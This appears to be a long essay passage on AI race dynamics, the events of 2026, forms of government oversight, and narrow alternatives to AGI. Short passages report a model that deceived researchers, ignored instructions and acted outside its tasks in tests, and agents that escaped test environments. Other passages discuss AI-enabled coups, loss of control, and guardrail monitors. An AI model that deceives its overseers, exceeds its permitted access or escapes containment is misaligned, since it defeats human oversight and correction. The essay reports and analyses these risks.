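Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a small mathematical model:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
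- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and that neither knows how capable either team is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. Each has a 50% chance of winning and would then succeed 80% of the time, so each has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its expected value to about 0.403. The other team also gains by making the same cut, but both teams then have a 50% chance of winning again and an expected value of only 0.395, which is less than they started with.

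The cuts continue until another one would no longer pay. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely, which costs ε/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

In the example, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half what it would be if both were completely safe. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 1, so there is no chance of disaster.

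Teams can become less safe when they know more about each other. Suppose both know that one has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, and *e* is again 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4. The weaker team would then choose a safety level just under 0.2 to win, because it prefers a small chance of success to none. To be secure, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.3, so that its rival cannot overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 70%. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e* (up to a maximum of 1), so halving the enmity would reduce the chance of disaster to 40% in this example. Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.

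These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for real companies. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work also makes a product better, since customers want agents that follow instructions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. If the firm responsible suffered most, it would have more reason to be careful.

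### Whether companies can restrain themselves

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real companies can watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, even without a government order. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

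This is a reason for hope, but the firms in the model care only about losing their future profits. They may race at a level of risk that shareholders would accept but that is far too high for everyone else. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one can then build a lead before its rival notices.

In the first model, teams can use information only to decide how many corners to cut. In the second, they can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace, and to speed up if it isn't. The second model is closer to how AI companies behave, so rules requiring them to disclose their progress would probably help.

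In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimated how much one company could achieve by slowing down alone. Gan considers three laboratories in the period after AI can automate the engineering of AI models but before it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable.

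| Case | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows as much as a common rule would require | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three race, but spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The laboratory that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the benefit that the common rule would. Making all three laboratories spend more on safety helps somewhat more than that, but they offset part of the benefit by racing harder.

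Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the attraction of winning so that the laboratories would race at the assumed 50%. The table therefore cannot show that real companies are racing or how dangerous a race would be, but it does show how little a company might achieve by stopping alone, even when the danger is very high.

### How well the events of 2026 fit

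On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

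A company that always traded safety for speed would have released it. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by withholding it, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and released the improved GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also have little use for an agent that ignores instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interests may have favoured the same decision. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if caution meant losing the lead.

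Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month fits the racing model better. Coxon had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. This makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-interested, though he could still be wrong. Fortune (2026) criticized him for producing no emails or specific examples and proposing no legislation.

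Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported part of Coxon's account. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In the racing model, that fear corresponds to a high value of *e*. A company that thinks its rivals' success would be nearly as bad as a disaster will take large risks to beat them, even if safety is its only reason for wanting to be first.

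People at the companies have also asked for limits on their own work. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees signed a July letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, although OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Competition could explain why the company went ahead, since both teams in the example would also prefer a rule that made them completely safe but cut corners without one.

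By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Departures can slow a company and attract public attention, but they also remove people who might have stopped a bad release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that staff who object can sometimes succeed, so those who leave give up real influence. The case for leaving is stronger for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable.

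Companies that try to slow down together face a legal problem. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for "pacing the frontier", and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

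The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, because sharing an opinion in public is not the same as agreeing to act on it. If there was an agreement, good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. A law that slowed every company down would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same statute are not colluding.

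### Who would control a safe AGI

If a company won the race and its AGI did exactly what it was told, the company would have enormous power. Rulers and chief executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that automated armies would not limit leaders in this way. AGI could also replace the officials, engineers and accountants whose cooperation a government or a company needs.

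In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a small group could use AI to seize power. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to whoever built them, or the group might have better AI than anyone else. Better alignment would not prevent this, since such a group would want a system that faithfully obeys its owner.

OpenAI's founders worried that AGI could give one person or group too much power. In a 2017 email later released through Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that a proposed structure for OpenAI could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

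In 2026 several companies had models of similar strength, which limited how far any of them could dominate the others. But in the racing model with μ and *e* both equal to 1, a single team would be completely safe, and each extra team adds danger. Merging all the companies would end the race but give one organisation control of AGI. Binding rules could in principle slow several companies without merging them.

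Those rules would give power to the government that enforced them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations urged the Trump administration to publish its framework for AI oversight. They argued that the public must be able to oversee any officials who review the most advanced models.

### Four forms of oversight

Supporters of outside oversight disagree about what form it should take. The main options differ in what they can make a company do and which danger they address.

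| Form | What it can compel | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence | Nothing until governments adopt it, then a halt | Loss of control |
| The EU's AI Act | Documents, evaluations, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | Poor testing, and some loss-of-control risks |
| The White House accord | Nothing | Poor testing |
| Liability under existing law | Compensation, usually after the harm | Unsafe products on sale |

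#### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition partly addresses the concentration of power, because it gives the public a say in whether anyone builds such a system.

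A ban that every country enforced would end the race to superintelligence, since nobody would fall behind by obeying it. But inspectors would need a test they could apply before a system existed. They could measure the computing power used in training, though better methods can produce equally capable systems with less. The ban would also do nothing about chatbots that give bad medical advice today, so it would not address Gebru and Torres's concerns.

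#### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which it might be willing to pay to reach AGI first. Losing access to the EU market would probably deter it more.

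The Act's original approach was close to what Gebru and Torres recommend. It sets duties according to a system's intended purpose, with stricter ones for uses such as hiring. General-purpose models didn't fit, so lawmakers added separate duties for them. Developers of the most powerful models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior. These duties can force a company to look for known harms, but they can't give a general-purpose model a specific intended purpose.

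The Act may also be weakest before release, when a model can already escape or break into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had got out of test environments. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to act until a company sold the model. Brookings, an American research institute, noted in a review of the summer's AI summits that the EU has also postponed parts of the Act.

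#### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 asks each of six companies to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on the ones that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

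- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Gan adds that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), the Brookings scholar Tom Wheeler objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get. An auditor can still find faults that a company has missed, but an audit against the company's own standards can't show the public whether those standards are high enough.

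The accord also does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each still has a reason to race. The accord could reduce risk by improving their safety work, as in the third row of Gan's table, but any improvement depends on how well the audits work, which Gan's model does not address.

#### Liability

Gebru prefers that courts hold companies responsible under existing laws. A court can look at what happened to a particular person and decide whether the developer should have prevented it, without needing a list of the model's intended uses in advance. Liability therefore suits products with no defined scope. It also rewards careful companies, because those that release products carelessly risk having to pay damages.

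The threat of liability is weaker for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $2 trillion that causes $20 trillion of damage would pay at most a tenth of the cost, and nobody could sue after human extinction. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts could award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. OpenAI might then have to pay far more for the break-in at Hugging Face than the damage the break-in caused there.

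### The case against tighter oversight

#### Rules that protect large companies

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading firms. If every developer had to pay for a $10 million audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue, while a small rival might have to close. Gebru's accusation that extinction warnings serve the companies' interests adds to this worry.

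AI companies want to help write the rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that AI executives asked the leaders of the G7 countries to share some oversight duties with them. It recommends accepting if governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce them. Those conditions are a sensible response to the risk that companies will capture their regulators. That risk is a stronger objection to letting companies design their own oversight than to oversight itself. Lawmakers can also spare small firms by applying the strictest duties only to the most powerful models.

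#### Rivals abroad

A country that slowed its AI companies might let another country take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already make this argument. It warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they seemed likely to fall behind otherwise. A race would also leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

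The objection is strongest if the first AGI would obey whoever built it. If nobody could control it, winning would be no protection. Even if the AGI would obey its builder, a country that is ahead can be somewhat cautious. In the racing model, the leader's safety level rises with its lead, so the leader can accept oversight and stay ahead if the delay is shorter than its lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two might slow down together, provided that the danger was great enough and each could see what the other was doing.

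#### Lost benefits

Even without foreign rivals, delaying AGI could lead to more deaths, because AGI might cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so a year's delay would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion).

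This calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour delay, and benefits other than saving lives, which would favour speed. Still, the result depends heavily on the size of the risk. On these figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile for someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, even if it removed only a hundredth of the danger. It would not be worthwhile for someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.075%, even if it removed the danger completely.

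## Building specific-purpose systems instead

Some critics of AGI would rather build other kinds of systems than build AGI more slowly. They propose tools that each do one job, collections of bounded services, or a system that answers questions without pursuing goals. Giving a system a stated job defines its scope, which Gebru and Torres say AGI lacks. Removing goals addresses the fear of losing control of the system. A system can have either feature without the other, so the proposals don't all remove the same danger.

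### One tool for one task

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". Gebru's institute, DAIR, sums up its programme in the title *Many models for many people*, meaning that small organisations build models for the communities they know. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute in February 2026, Gebru said that nobody designs a single vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people and a helicopter, by both land and sea. In medicine, she would build a model that estimates how likely a scan is to show a tumour rather than attempt a "superhuman doctor".

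She considers speech recognition a well-defined task because the input is a recording and the output should be the words in it, so engineers can compare the two. Older speech recognisers misheard words, she says, but OpenAI's Whisper, a single model that transcribes and translates many languages, sometimes invents text. In one of her examples, someone said "I think he was wearing a necklace", and Whisper produced a sentence about a man with a "terror knife" who had killed people. Doctors use Whisper to transcribe patient notes, and if the recording isn't kept, nobody can catch such an error.

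Whisper is an awkward example for her, because transcription is a defined task even when one model does it in many languages. The knife it invented shows that a broader model can make a new and worse kind of mistake. But the mistake was easy to recognise because the task was defined, and people knew what a correct transcript would look like.

### Te Hiku Media's language tools

Gebru often praises Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand. It builds software for te reo Māori, the Māori language, which declined rapidly in the first half of the 20th century. The station's speech-to-text model transcribes recordings, including its archive of native speakers, and its Rongo app helps learners practise pronunciation.

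Te Hiku, the station, has been archiving its broadcasts since 1990. To train its first speech recogniser, it also asked the public for recordings. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that the station collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Te Hiku had another 3,500 hours of audio from native speakers. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that when an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused because its work had to serve Māori people first.

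Te Hiku measures the model by its word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

The error rate in transcribing Māori speech fell from 27% to 10% as the team increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and adopted a better type of neural network (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*). Language specialists also read the transcripts, because a model can have a lower error rate and still write worse Māori.

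One upgrade shows why that matters. The existing model tended to drop text when a second person started speaking. The team made a 60-minute test from radio news segments with several voices, then trained a new model on clips that joined different speakers together. Its error rate improved, but it no longer transcribed a local accent reliably. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like "hakamua". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

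The team refused to release the model. They suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had taught it to write every "h" sound as "h". Adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variation and over 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages solved the problem, and the error rate fell again. The new model also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence, but the team would have released it with that fault because either word was grammatical.

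This is good evidence for Gebru's approach. Because the specialists knew who would use the model, they could judge which faults were tolerable, which they could not have done from the error rate alone. Even so, NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives the model's accuracy as 92% for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes te reo with English, which may be good enough for a first draft of a radio transcript but not for a prescription. A transcriber poses no risk of escaping human control, since it produces text and then stops.

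### Drexler's AI services

A transcriber does very little of what people want from AGI, but the engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks that enough bounded systems could together do all of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls this "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a task, such as translating a document, and some develop new services for jobs that nobody has automated. In a 2018 talk on the Effective Altruism website, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

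Suppose a city wants a bridge. An AGI agent might take building it as a goal and work until the bridge was standing. With specific-purpose systems, one system would propose designs, another would check the loads and a third would estimate the costs, while engineers chose among the results. Each system would finish when it returned its answer, so it would gain nothing by acquiring resources or preventing anyone from switching it off.

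Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to counter the argument from loss of control. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a very intelligent system can have a small goal that ends with the task. He also argues that a system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, may need to know a lot about medicine to translate a medical paper.

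Drexler's proposal gives each AI service a defined scope and removes most of its reason to seek power. He expects these services to speed up AI research, with people directing the work, so the proposal does not slow progress. But he writes that they also bring "ample risks", including help for malicious people and for anyone trying to build a dangerous AGI agent. He adds that researchers need to study further how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging.

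### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio would keep the broad intelligence and remove the goals. The "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

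The sum runs over all the theories, weighting each by its probability given the data. Suppose an agent wants to delete a large file to free up space, as in Gray Swan's test. There is a 90% probability that the file is left over from an old job and a 10% probability that another team is using it. If deleting it would do harm only under the second theory, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10%. A system that considered only the most likely theory would treat the deletion as safe.

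An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to explain why people wrote it. Bengio and colleagues also want to keep it from influencing the events it predicts. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election might discourage the candidate's supporters from voting, so a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. They would therefore keep the training objective independent of the effects of the system's answers. Users could also ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist.

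Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could help scientists, support research on safer AI and act as a guardrail for agents by blocking any action that was too likely to cause harm. The guardrail would have to track the total risk as well as the risk of each action. If it allowed every action with a risk below one in 1,000, an agent that took 1,000 independent actions just under that limit would have about a 63% chance of doing harm at least once.

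A Scientist AI would answer questions on any subject, so it would have no defined scope. But its probabilities would be easier to check than advice, because about 10% of the events it gives a 10% chance should happen. That provides part of the missing specification, at least for questions whose answers people eventually learn. The system could still be misused, since an honest explanation of how a virus spreads could help an attacker. The proposal was still a research plan in 2025. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make the system safer because its training objective has a single best solution, but real training only approximates that solution.

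### Specialisation for the sake of performance

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for building specialized systems because they expect these to work better than general ones. They say that even people are not generally intelligent. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no real brain has enough of these.

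Their mathematical argument uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a system has seen "yes" three times and must predict the next answer. For every possible world in which the answer is "yes", there is another in which it is "no", so a rule that continues the pattern does no better on average than one that reverses it. So no method can be best at everything. But the problems people care about come from one world, in which patterns often continue, and a single method can be good at many of them.

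Their practical argument is stronger. A system with limited resources may do worse at one task because it is also learning another. Researchers call this negative transfer. If Te Hiku's team was right about the English recordings, the trouble with "h" was a clear example of this. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people should not use one AI both to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

The goal they propose is still very broad. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It would not have a clear scope itself, even if each specialist it produced did. A system that could quickly learn to be better than people at hacking or persuasion would have much of the capability that worries those who fear losing control, even if it were called specialised.

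| Proposal | Does it supply a scope? | Does it remove independent goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific tools (Gebru) | Yes | Yes, for tools that only process an input |
| AI services (Drexler) | For each service, but not for every combination | Mostly, though some services would be agents |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | No, but its probabilities can be checked | Yes, if the method works |
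| Adaptable specialists (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Only for each finished specialist | It doesn't try to |

### Accuracy and cost

AlphaFold is the usual example of what a specialist can achieve, but protein structure is an unusually good subject for one, with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Speech recognition for Bambara, a language spoken mainly in Mali, is a harder test because data are scarce. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) compares small and large models:

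| Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Bambara-only model with 114 million weights | 48% |
| Whisper large-v2, adapted to Bambara | 59% |
| Larger model with 7 billion weights | 75% |
| Whisper large-v2, unadapted | 107% |
| Whisper large-v3, unadapted | 121% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. If someone says ten words and a model writes twelve, all of them wrong, the rate is 120%. The small model beat one about 60 times its size, and it should also be much cheaper to run. But it still got nearly half the words wrong, and the comparison with unadapted Whisper is rather unfair because OpenAI did not design Whisper for Bambara. Adapting a general model to the job removed almost half of its errors. The results are therefore clearer evidence for the value of the right data than for the value of narrow systems.

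General models have done better where a problem needs ideas from several fields. An OpenAI model that wasn't built for the task disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI has also used a general model to design proteins with help from specialised models. For many scientific problems, such a combination may work better than either kind alone.

Specific-purpose systems can be cheap. The New Zealand government gave Te Hiku $13 million for a platform that also covers Pacific languages and New Zealand English, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that a $400,000 computing cluster would save DAIR almost $2 million a year in cloud fees, but that saving comes from owning computers instead of renting them, and a general model could run on either. Specific-purpose systems also have to be built one at a time. If each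 cost $5 million, a thousand would cost $5 billion, and a single model that did all thousand jobs tolerably might be better value.

### Tools that become agents

Customers already push small developers to build broader systems. Gebru says potential clients told small organisations working on Ethiopian or Ghanaian languages to come back when they covered more languages. She proposes a federation in which each group keeps its own models but customers use a single interface. The combined service would still be a language service with a stated scope, because the interface would only pass each request to the right model.

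Combining tools is riskier when one tool's output determines what another does. With 100 tools, there are 970,200 ways to run three different ones in sequence. As Dobbe points out, safety belongs to the whole system, so three tools that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A hospital could test one fixed sequence, such as a transcriber followed by a program that summarises notes for a doctor to check, but it could not test every sequence if software chose a new one for each request. The collection would then be a general system with no defined scope, even though each tool had one.

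Fortune (2025) describes a start-up, Not Diamond, that sells software for choosing among AI models. The company found that 85% of businesses using AI used more than one model. Some of the market therefore resembles Drexler's picture, although Not Diamond's software makes the separate models feel like a single system.

Bounded tools can also be turned into agents. A short program could query a Scientist AI for the command most likely to fix a fault, run that command, send back the result and repeat. Developers turned language models into agents in much this way, although the models only predicted text. Many users would want an agent because it saves them from carrying out every step themselves. Drexler argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. That may be true for society as a whole, but an individual owner would value an agent that could earn money unsupervised.

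Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail partly because they think people may build such agents anyway. The guardrail would protect people only if whoever ran the agent left it on. A company whose rivals had removed theirs would be under pressure to remove its own, so this proposal needs outside rules as much as AGI does.

### Harm from narrow systems

A defined task can itself be harmful. Gebru counts surveillance among the "bad things" in her own field of computer vision. In Dobbe's example of a government that uses face recognition for persecution, better testing would only make the system more useful to that government.

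Some narrow systems could also contribute to a catastrophe. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that when they set their drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals, but suggesting them did not require general intelligence. A clear scope lets people examine a system's purpose before they build it, but this only helps if they are willing to reject some purposes.

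### What people would give up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told the US Senate that the potential benefits of safe AGI are enormous (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). Supporters of alternatives to AGI think these could provide most of the same benefits. Drexler expects AI services to do so, and Bengio and colleagues think a system without goals could still propose scientific theories and design experiments.

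Gebru doubts that the benefits exist. She told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist", and asked in the AI Now interview why anyone needs chatbots. Jaiswal adds that hunger and climate change do not persist simply because people lack intelligence. That is a fair reply to promises of utopia, but it doesn't apply to problems that people were unable to solve, such as the mathematical problems solved in 2026. A system built only for mathematics might also have solved them, since proofs have an exact standard of correctness.

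The loss would probably be largest for small, unusual jobs. Nobody will commission and test a special tool to move one economist's playlists to Spotify, but a general agent managed it with some supervision. There are many errands like this, and together they may be worth a great deal. Minority languages are also small markets, but general models have often served their speakers badly. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complains that global technology companies still lag behind in te reo.

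How much people would have to give up also depends on which argument they accept. Someone who fears only a future superintelligence could keep today's general models and give up the added benefits of more powerful ones. Gebru's argument applies to the chatbots already on sale, so following it would mean withdrawing them or limiting them to tested uses.
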